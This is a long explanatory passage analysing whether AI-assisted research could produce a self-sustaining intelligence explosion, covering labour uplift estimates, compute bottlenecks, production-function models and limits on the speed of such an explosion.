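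The effort column is nevertheless more reliable than the labour column. Cotra converts effort to labour by squaring the increase in pace, and halving the logarithm reverses this. If labour matters less than Cotra assumes, the inferred labour uplift is larger but each unit adds less to effort, so the gain in effort stays about the same. That gain depends mainly on how much faster algorithms are improving and how much harder the remaining ideas have become to find.

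Each point added about 2 per cent to research effort in the first half of the year and nearly 6 per cent in the second. Both figures depend on the uplift in May, which nobody measured well. The rise would also be smaller if the uplift in November was below ten. With Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 for AI's contribution, and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, the November uplift would be about five, and each point since May would have added about 7 per cent to labour and 3 per cent to research effort.

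Staff reports suggest different timing. If staff were four times as productive in April and 12 times as productive in October, labour rose by about 7 per cent per point over those six months. The rise from 1.25 to 4 times over the previous seven months implies about the same rate, if the models were already improving at the faster pace. If these reports are accurate, the gain per point is higher than it was before mid-2025 but has been roughly flat since.

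Feedback strength is well below one in every row, although progress at Anthropic has doubled. Both can be true because feedback strength describes what would happen if staff and chips stopped growing, and they are still growing. Suppose they still triple the company's research effort every year. If AI adds 5.5 per cent to effort for each point of capability and gains 30 points a year, it multiplies effort by another five, so effort grows about sixteenfold a year. With returns of one, this can support a sixteenfold yearly improvement in algorithms, about 2.5 times the old pace. Cotra thought algorithms had to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. AI's help is therefore just about large enough to keep Anthropic at its new pace as long as the company keeps adding people and chips, but progress would slow if it stopped adding them.

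Higher returns to research would change the numbers but probably not the conclusion. At returns of 2.1, with a point value of 4 to match the growth in scores, feedback strength in the latest half-year would be about 0.47. If chips for experiments didn't matter, the labour gain of 11 per cent would bring it to 0.93. Under most of these assumptions, the gain per point would still have to double or triple for the loop to sustain itself. That gain may have more than doubled between the two halves of the past year, so its current level offers little reassurance about the next few models.

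### Davidson's three stages

Davidson examined the same question by dividing the feedback loop into three stages. A higher capability score gives a company more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort leads to a higher score. The first two stages together make up the gain in effort per point, and the third covers the other two factors in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

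The biggest change METR's assessment made to Davidson's view was about how much labour a gain in capability provides. Anthropic's researchers seem to have gained a great deal of labour while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Davidson had expected that much extra labour to require a much larger rise in the scores, and now thinks a given gain in capability provides much more labour.

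The table does not contradict this, although its average for the past year is slightly below the old 9 per cent. That older figure relied on a fourfold gain that few outsiders believed. With Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold gain, each of the same 16 points would have been worth less than 6 per cent more labour, compared with 11 per cent in the latest half-year.

Davidson's view on whether extra labour produces extra effort changed much less. On the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, faster growth in labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against that view. In the first version of the analysis, posted on November 12, Davidson wrote that this evidence ruled out strong bottleneck views held by some economists, and that the link between labour and effort was stronger than expected.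 In the November 18 version, Davidson wrote only that the evidence counts against the most extreme view, and that the link is "slightly stronger" than expected.

The more cautious wording seems justified. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also expanded its computing power for experiments, then labour and chips grew together, and we can learn little from the company's progress about what labour can do when chips are scarce.

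Davidson finds a milder view of bottlenecks more plausible, in which a shortage of chips limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. A doubling is too small to test that view, and it also doesn't test whether researchers need ever larger training runs to discover or benefit from new algorithms. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

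Davidson slightly raised the estimate of how much capability a given amount of research effort produces. Some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress becoming easier, for example when companies began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should raise this estimate by more, unless they think extra hiring or more chips for experiments explain it.

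Davidson thinks the evidence supports accelerating progress after full automation, but not overwhelmingly, and that "it could still go either way". Lifland and colleagues are more confident that an explosion is coming. Davidson is cautious partly because the three links multiply. If a capability gain supplied twice as much labour as expected, but a shortage of chips halved what each unit of labour achieved, the loop would be no stronger than expected. METR's evidence bears most directly on the supply of labour, while Davidson's doubts mostly concern what that labour can achieve later, when there is much more of it and the supply of chips hasn't kept up.

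### How to measure the gain properly

A better estimate would need numbers that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues list measures they think companies could publish without giving away much. The most important are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company, how it divides its research spending among people, data, chips for experiments and chips for running AI, and how many of its technical advances come from AI.

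Spending figures would allow an estimate that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the last dollar spent on each input should buy about the same amount of progress. If an input takes 10 per cent of the budget, 1 per cent more of it should then add about 0.1 per cent to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with estimates of how far a better model can substitute for more AI researchers. Older studies imply that a gain of one ECI point helps as much as 15 to 30 per cent more computing power for running AI researchers.

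If the company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one more point adds about 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. To reach 15 per cent, it would have to spend at least half the budget on them. At the lower estimate, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough.

This method gives a lower answer than the labour uplifts, but its inputs are weak. The figure of 15 to 30 per cent relies on research from 2023 and combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. No company publishes what it spends on running AI for research. The method also assumes that companies have already adjusted their budgets to what AI can do, which is doubtful when OpenAI's internal use grew a hundredfold in half a year. Even so, regular figures for this share would show whether the gain per point was rising, while revealing little about how a company trains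 its models.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track similar quantities, including how much of the research budget goes on computing power rather than people and how researchers divide their time. Time records would help check Kwa's estimate. If Anthropic's researchers still spend about half their day coding, the simple square-root calculation is roughly right. If they have moved sharply towards or away from coding, Kwa could work out how well coding substitutes for other tasks, and therefore how much AI speeds up each hour of coding.

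Experiments could measure how labour and computing power combine to produce research progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. This would be expensive, although a company could save money by varying the amount of AI labour rather than the size of its human teams. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

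If the managers answered that doubling either labour or computing power would raise progress by 40 per cent, and that doubling both would double it, that would fit Cotra's assumption that the two matter equally. If they said 10 per cent for either one alone but still 100 per cent for both, extra labour would add very little without extra chips. Managers' guesses may be wrong, but they know what their own teams are waiting for. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate these effects from past prices of labour and computing power was inconclusive.

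Randomised trials of AI tools have become harder to run because people no longer want to work without the tools. In METR's second study, 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they were withholding tasks for this reason. The study was also losing developers, because a growing share said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour.

Trials that compare two models would avoid much of this problem, since nobody would have to give up AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability, because the total benefit of AI doesn't show how much the next improvement will add. Suppose a company gave half its researchers a model five points better than the one the others used. If each point brings an 11 per cent labour gain, as estimated for the latest half-year, the researchers with the better model should get about 1.7 times as much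 done as the others. If labour makes up half of research effort, meeting the 15 per cent threshold would require a labour gain of 31 per cent a point, and they should then get almost five times as much done. Even a fairly noisy trial could distinguish those results. The trial would still miss work that nobody attempts until a better model makes it possible, and after a few months its results would describe models that the company had already replaced.

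Any such trial has to measure the value of the work as well as its speed. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in its May survey of technical workers, defining value by what the workers, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

METR has also proposed measuring what AI can do on its own by its "expenditure horizon". According to The Decoder, METR compares what an AI agent and a person each have to spend to achieve the same improvement, counting wages, computing power for experiments and the cost of running the AI. The AI is usually cheaper for small improvements and the person for large ones, and the horizon is the budget at which they cost the same. Researchers could track it across successive models on problems from real AI development to see how much each capability gain widens the range of research that is worth handing over to AI.

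Some of the necessary data already exist. METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic let it examine information including metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, scores for unreleased models and the company's own analyses of the speed-up from AI. If Anthropic agreed, METR or another outside evaluator with the same access could calculate the gain per point privately and publish only the result, even if the details stayed redacted.

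## Could a shortage of computing power stop the speed-up from growing?

A shortage of computing power could stop the speed-up from growing, but the evidence doesn't show whether that would happen when progress is three times as fast as its historical rate or thirty times. Better AI gives a company more research labour, but no more chips to test ideas, run its AI researchers or train the finished model. If extra labour can't make up for a shortage of chips, each new model could supply far more labour than the last and still add little to total research effort.

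### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. A delivery firm with one van gains little from hiring a tenth driver, so vans and drivers are complements. In AI research, labour can replace chips if careful thought lets a team skip most of its experiments, but not if the only way to find out which of ten ideas works is to try all ten.

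Economists often describe this with the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights for labour and chips, it is

research effort = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is labour, human and AI together, and both start at 1. The inputs have equal weights, so at the start 1 per cent more of either adds half a per cent to research effort. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is above zero, the inputs are substitutes, and effort can grow without limit as labour grows. When ρ is below zero, they are complements. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so effort approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, and there is no ceiling. Cotra's rule that the labour uplift is the square of the increase in pace comes from this case.

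Suppose chips stay fixed and ρ is −0.2, a mild bottleneck. With 100 times the labour, L^ρ is 0.40, the average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, and raising that to the power of −5 gives about 6.

| Labour | Effort with a mild bottleneck (ρ = −0.2) | Effort in the Cobb–Douglas case (ρ = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| 100,000 times | 19.9 | 316 |
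| Unlimited | 32 | Unlimited |

With ten times the labour, the two cases are almost the same. With 1,000 times, they differ by a factor of three.

Progress can also stop accelerating long before effort nears the ceiling. Under full automation with a fixed supply of chips, feedback strength is the returns to research multiplied by the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1 per cent. That percentage stays at 0.5 in the Cobb–Douglas case. With the mild bottleneck, it falls to 0.39 after a tenfold increase in labour and to 0.20 after a thousandfold one.

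If returns are four, the top of Forethought's range before it allowed for fixed chips, feedback strength starts at two, well above the threshold of one. It stays at two in the Cobb–Douglas case, but with the mild bottleneck it falls to one once AI labour has grown 243-fold. Research effort has by then risen 7.6-fold, but ideas have also become harder to find, so progress is only about 1.9 times as fast as at the start, assuming no duplicated work. After that, progress slows. With returns of two, progress would never accelerate.

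### What AI companies' budgets suggest

One way to estimate ρ is to look at what companies do when chips get cheaper relative to researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) takes this approach with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

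They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage rise in chips per researcher when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to chip prices. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so σ is one in the Cobb–Douglas case and below one for complements. If chip prices halve relative to wages, a company with a σ of 0.5 buys 41 per cent more chips per researcher, and its chip spending falls relative to its wage bill. If σ is 2.5, it buys 5.7 times as many chips per researcher, and its chip spending nearly triples relative to its wage bill.

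Computing power became much cheaper during the period, while wages did not, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was therefore high, at 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

Their other specification counts experiments instead of chips. It assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest models, so the number a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model (up to a constant factor, if smaller tests are informative). The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

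The answer reverses because experiments became more expensive even as calculations became cheaper. If calculations become half as expensive but a frontier model needs ten times as many, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. Companies were therefore spending a growing share of their budgets on experiments that were getting more expensive relative to wages, as buyers do when they can't easily use something else instead.

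The condition for an explosion depends on which version is right. If σ is above one, Whitfill and Wu's condition is the familiar one, that the returns to research exceed one. If σ is below one, new ideas must get easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, even a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong. The raw-chips version uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding frontier model size to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. The raw-chips estimate is also less stable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That would make labour and chips complements, although with equal weights the ceiling would still be more than 300 times the starting effort.

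The frontier-experiment version stayed near or below zero in every check, but it assumes, very roughly, that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu took that ratio from one reported figure for OpenAI in 2024. The fixed ratio makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so research compute drops out of the estimate. The estimate then depends on whether companies employed fewer people when wages were high relative to chip prices, given the size of their models. They barely did, but companies that were all growing quickly might have hired at much the same rate whatever the price of chips.

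Even the figure of a third is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Whitfill and Wu are among Cunningham's co-authors, so they share in the paper's judgement that their attempt was inconclusive.

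### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

The history of algorithms gives a better reason to expect a bottleneck. Many of the most valuable improvements save little compute in small models but a lot in large ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, companies would lose part of the benefit of such improvements and might never notice some of them.

By an earlier estimate, language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of that gain. They trained small models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but when they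 combined the components in one model, the gain was only 7.9-fold.

They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grew. The savings from most components didn't. The large exception was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM from 2017. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the trend to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023 implies that switching to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

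A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data also became more valuable with scale. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The reconstructed gains come to 3,360-fold, not 22,000-fold. The exact multiples are uncertain because the reconstruction extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters to ones trained with vastly more compute. The two changes still accounted for most of these gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the slope by a quarter in either direction.

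A steady measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore come from growing compute, without any new ideas. If a company trained the same design of Transformer every year, each time on more compute, its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM. They would show no improvement when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports much smaller efficiency gains when compute is fixed. With compute growing as it did, projected efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. At a constant, fairly small amount of compute, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the Transformer.

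On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is half the larger one. If the same proportion held for future research, the returns to research would also halve once chips stopped growing. Tadepalli's central estimate for frontier AI would fall from 1.07 to 0.54, and even the estimate of 1.89 for language models would end up slightly below one. (Forethought's halved range for the returns already allows for fixed chips, so nobody should apply both reductions.)

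A fixed supply of chips could also make new algorithms harder to discover. An idea that looks mediocre in a small test might be excellent at a scale the company doesn't have enough chips to try. In a guest article for Epoch AI, researchers from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. They found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances, and couldn't simply scale them up from small versions.

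In an extreme case, better algorithms would, past some point, stop raising capability unless training compute also grew. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. A company with automated researchers could then discover many better algorithms and have no computer large enough to benefit from them.

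In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that the length of tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, so slower growth in compute would mean proportionally slower progress. Task length and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. But the model assumes that software alone can't drive an explosion, so it shows what would follow if compute and algorithms were tightly linked, and provides only limited evidence that they are.

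### Ways around the bottleneck

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the most detailed case that these limits may be weaker than they look. It begins with the estimates of ρ that sceptics borrow from the rest of the economy. Estimates for labour and physical capital run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the starting pace. One well-known estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of 5.7.

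Those estimates may not transfer to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best, and the median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the median is roughly right, a ceiling of 5.7 must be too low, because a workforce as good as the best current employees would exceed it.

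Long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually invent new ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. A factory might need decades to do that, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

The most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs in the production function then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore no longer depends on the compute bottleneck, and returns above one are again enough.

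Better algorithms ease a shortage of computing power only if experiments on models of a given capability remain informative. If experiments have to keep up with the frontier, better algorithms don't help, because companies use them to build a more capable frontier model with the same compute, and an experiment a hundredth of that size still takes a hundredth of the chips. The disagreement about compute bottlenecks is therefore largely about how small a useful experiment can be.

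Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this argument. If most of the measured progress came from running the Transformer at ever larger scale, that progress could have continued with few new discoveries and few frontier experiments.

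AI labour could also help a company choose its experiments better, design them more carefully, stop failures early, and make every program in the training process run faster. Forethought thinks that with unlimited labour of this kind, a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible and one below 30 times is somewhat implausible. A sceptic could disagree, since nobody has tried it and the little evidence on autonomous work is mixed. When METR measured the expenditure horizon on the nanoGPT contest, AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the agents' performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. A company that could only run more copies of those agents would gain little, even with enough chips, so Davidson's case depends on the agents also getting better at research.

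There may be several routes to much better AI, and a company needs only one that isn't held back by a shortage of chips. It might learn to predict large-scale results from small tests, build better software around finished models, or have its models generate useful training data. The production function treats research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Davidson thinks research may be more like a choice among several such chains.

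The dependence on scale might also be partly a matter of choice. Developers have had growing amounts of compute, so they have looked for algorithms that use it well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do. Economists call this shift directed technical change. Nobody knows how many such algorithms there are to find, and past progress is a poor guide because companies had little reason to look for them.

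Scale-dependent algorithms could even make an explosion more likely. Each increase in computing power may open up a new set of improvements, and the Forethought notes point out that we have little reason to expect each set to be the same size as the last. If AI took over research just after a large increase in computing power, it might find many good ideas that nobody could test before.

Davidson's preferred range for ρ was −0.2 to 0. Forethought concluded that chips would probably not block an explosion in its early stages, since the two ends of that range don't differ much until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems too generous, because the table above shows that after labour has grown a thousandfold, research effort is already three times as high at one end as at the other. The mild bottleneck can also push feedback strength below one well before that.

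In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. Davidson defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year, without more hardware.

### What a doubled pace rules out

Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, according to METR, without faster growth in training compute. The production function shows which bottlenecks this rules out. Cotra estimated that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress. The table gives the labour uplift needed for that faster algorithmic improvement at different values of ρ. The assumptions are that labour and chips mattered equally before AI, that chips for experiments kept growing at their old rate, and that ideas have not yet become noticeably harder to find. The ceilings on overall progress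 use Ho and colleagues' split between algorithms and training compute. All the results are this reference's own calculations.

| ρ | Ceiling on algorithmic progress | Ceiling on overall progress | Labour uplift needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None | 6 to 9 |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 18 times | 8 to 12 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 3.5 times | 11 to 22 |
| −1 | 2 times | 1.5 times | Impossible |

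If the assumptions hold, the bottleneck can't be as tight as in the bottom row, because progress has already passed that row's ceiling. Strict proportionality between compute and progress also fits badly, at least over a single year. The other three rows remain possible. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12, which is compatible with a ceiling of either 3.5 or 18, and a somewhat lower uplift would be compatible with having no ceiling.

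If ρ is −0.4, a company that has reached twice the historical rate can never quite double its pace again without more chips than it would have had anyway. If ρ is −0.2, it could still reach about nine times its current pace. So the ceiling Davidson finds plausible, at several times today's pace, remains possible.

Even the bottom row of the table could still be correct if the assumptions are wrong. If the true speed-up is 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, progress is still below the tightest ceiling. And if Anthropic also expanded its supply of chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, the table's ceilings don't apply.

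METR's finding also comes from a case where training compute kept growing at its old rate. Anthropic's models were still getting larger, so its researchers could benefit from algorithms that work best at a new scale. But self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to keep speeding up when the supply of chips is fixed, and no AI company has been in that position.

A second tenfold increase in labour would distinguish these cases much better than the first. Going from 10 to 100 times the original labour would raise research effort 3.2-fold in the Cobb–Douglas case, 2.2-fold if ρ is −0.2, and 1.6-fold if ρ is −0.4.

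## What would limit the speed and length of an explosion?

Even if a company had enough chips, an intelligence explosion would eventually slow down. AI might be able to improve only some parts of the work, the remaining ideas might become too hard to find, and the time it takes to build each new model would limit the pace of progress. Even with these limits, the change could be very large. In one simulation, there was about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would fit three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in ten.

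### When AI improves only part of training

AI will probably help with some parts of building a model more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI can't improve. In their example, the cost of training a model is the sum of the costs of two processes, and AI helps improve only one.

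Suppose two processes each start out using 50 units of computing power, and AI makes only one of them more and more efficient.

| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Its cost | Total cost | Its share of the total | Overall efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 11% | 1.78 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 6% | 1.88 |
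| Unlimited | 0 | 50 | 0% | 2 |

If AI doubled the efficiency of its process every month, overall efficiency would rise by 33 per cent in the first month but only 6 per cent in the fourth. Each doubling saves less than the one before because the process already uses fewer resources. This also weakens the feedback loop. After four months, a further 1 per cent improvement in the process would help the next model only about an eighth as much as it did at the start.

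AlphaEvolve, for example, made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The calculation must therefore have taken up about 5 per cent of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5 per cent.

How long a spurt lasts depends on the share of the cost that AI can't reduce. If that share is half, AI can at most double overall efficiency, but if it is only 5 per cent, the limit is a twentyfold gain. After that, overall efficiency improves only as fast as people improve the part that AI can't. A new spurt can begin if AI learns to improve that part too.

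Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and least where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of network. That gap would matter because a new network design, the Transformer, was the largest single source of the past efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could trace.

### Better at AI research than at anything else

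The feedback loop depends on what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability, which helps with AI research. Narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability, which affects the rest of the economy, kept growing at an ordinary pace.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles twice in one year, four times in the next and eight times in the year after. If each doubling adds 4 points of broad capability in the first year, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, capability rises by 8 points every year. Customers would see steady progress even though the pace of algorithmic progress inside the company was doubling every year.

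Each doubling might add less than the last because some abilities need data that nobody has. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so existing methods might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms, but not at work with little good training data. Even a narrow acceleration would probably also include much of mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and could later spread to other work.

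A narrow explosion would bring in less money than a broad one. Better AI brings in money for more chips only if customers find it more useful, so the economic feedback loop would stay weak and the company would depend on the chips it already had. But a company with superhuman AI researchers could have them work on the missing abilities. Broad capability would then lag only until they solved the shortage of data, if better research can solve it.

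### Would friction stop the loop?

AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks several kinds of friction will prevent runaway self-improvement. In the March 2026 post *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI and predicts rapid progress for a year or more. But Lambert expects the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because adding more agents and chips brings more repetition and waste.

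Part of the trouble is that AI is good at improving one number at a time. Agents can already lower a model's loss on a test set, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the challenge of good post-training (the stages after a model learns to predict text) is in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. OpenAI's training record gives this argument some support, because loss began to fall much faster with no matching change in trend in the capability indexes.

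Lambert also doubts that anyone can make good use of thousands of agents. Giving a researcher three or four agents is a large gain, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions. Lambert compares the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction p of a job can be shared among n workers, then

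speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90 per cent of a job can be shared among AI agents, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 agents 9.2 times as fast, and a million agents not quite ten times as fast. The speed-up levels off because, with many agents, nearly all the time goes to the 10 per cent that can't be shared.

The last kind of friction is political. People in a company compete for computing power, and Lambert thinks managers are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments from start to finish on their own.

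A reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction is permanent or will fade as models get better at dividing up research. Amdahl's law can't be used to settle this, because p, the share of the work that can be sped up, is an input to the law. If AI learned to choose the tasks as well as carry them out, p would grow and the limit on the speed-up would keep rising.

Another reader, who thinks a rapid explosion is likely, had replied in more detail to an earlier article, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. This reader agreed that automating coding alone would speed up research only modestly, perhaps threefold. A larger speed-up would need AI that beats people at the whole job of research, including the messy parts. But people took only about ten years to get from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current boom in neural networks, to GPT-4. The reader therefore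 guessed that people without AI help could get from excellent AI coders to excellent AI researchers in 3 to 10 years, and that AI help would shorten this considerably.

Developers could also train models in research judgement, either by checking in small experiments whether a model's ideas improved results or by having the model predict how training runs would turn out. As for the politics, the reader pointed out that AI researchers who made fast progress would save far more computing power than they used, so managers would have good reason to give them chips.

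METR's evidence from Anthropic fits parts of both views. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own, much as Lambert describes, but the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. If the pace held steady at that higher level, progress on a capability index would still be linear, so Lambert's forecast fails only if the pace keeps rising.

### More workers or more kinds of work

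Tadepalli sets two conditions for an explosion, one on efficiency (work per chip) and one on capability (the share of research tasks AI can do). These conditions show more exactly when adding AI workers helps. In the standard Jones model, efficiency and capability are interchangeable, so enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

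Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and its research needs many tasks in fixed proportions. In the table, AI labour is the number of people AI could replace on the tasks it can do, and total research is the number of people it would take to produce the same amount of research without AI.

| AI labour | Share of tasks AI can do | Total research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 50% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 50% | 200 |
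| 300 | 90% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 90% | 1,000 |

In the top row, people have to do half the work, so 100 people limit the company to the output of 200 researchers, and two-thirds of the AI labour sits idle. Making the AI ten times as efficient leaves even more of it idle. Teaching it new tasks helps more at first, but once all 300 AI workers and all 100 people are busy, the company has no spare AI labour and further tasks add nothing. To reach the output of 1,000 researchers, the company needs both improvements.

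Efficiency gains and capability gains also feed back differently. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they add AI workers who can find more efficiency gains. Capability gains raise the limit set by the people who do the remaining tasks, but they don't add workers. Once a fixed workforce is fully busy, its progress slows again as ideas get harder to find.

Fixed proportions are the strictest case. In Tadepalli's central case, plentiful work on some tasks partly makes up for a shortage on others, so 100 people who had to do half the tasks could support the work of at most about 590 researchers, compared with 200 under fixed proportions.

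Tadepalli's estimates suggest that Lambert's kind of friction is the smaller problem. Slow efficiency gains alone prevented an explosion in 37 per cent of the simulations, and slow capability gains alone in 7 per cent. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did. But the capability estimate relies on METR's well-specified test tasks, which leave out the work Lambert has in mind, so the human share could be shrinking more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

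### When the remaining ideas get too hard

Feedback strength can rise above the threshold, stay there for a time and fall back. Burtsev shows this with a scale on which 0 is today's AI and 1 is the most that the current approach to building AI can reach. As AI approaches 1, progress gets harder without limit. Meanwhile the share of AI's potential help that reaches the next model rises from a half towards all of it, as companies become better at using AI's contributions. Burtsev's reproduction number, which plays the part of feedback strength, is then

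reproduction number = a × (share of help that gets through) × (1 − capability) / 2

where *a* is how much a gain in capability could help later research. The second factor rises with capability and the third falls. If *a* is 3, the reproduction number is 0.75 today. It passes one when AI is about a tenth of the way along the scale, peaks at 1.06, and drops below one again at three-tenths.

To see how this affects timing, Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, in line with two surveys of experts. The peak values below are calculated from Burtsev's formula.

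| Strength of AI's help (*a*) | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

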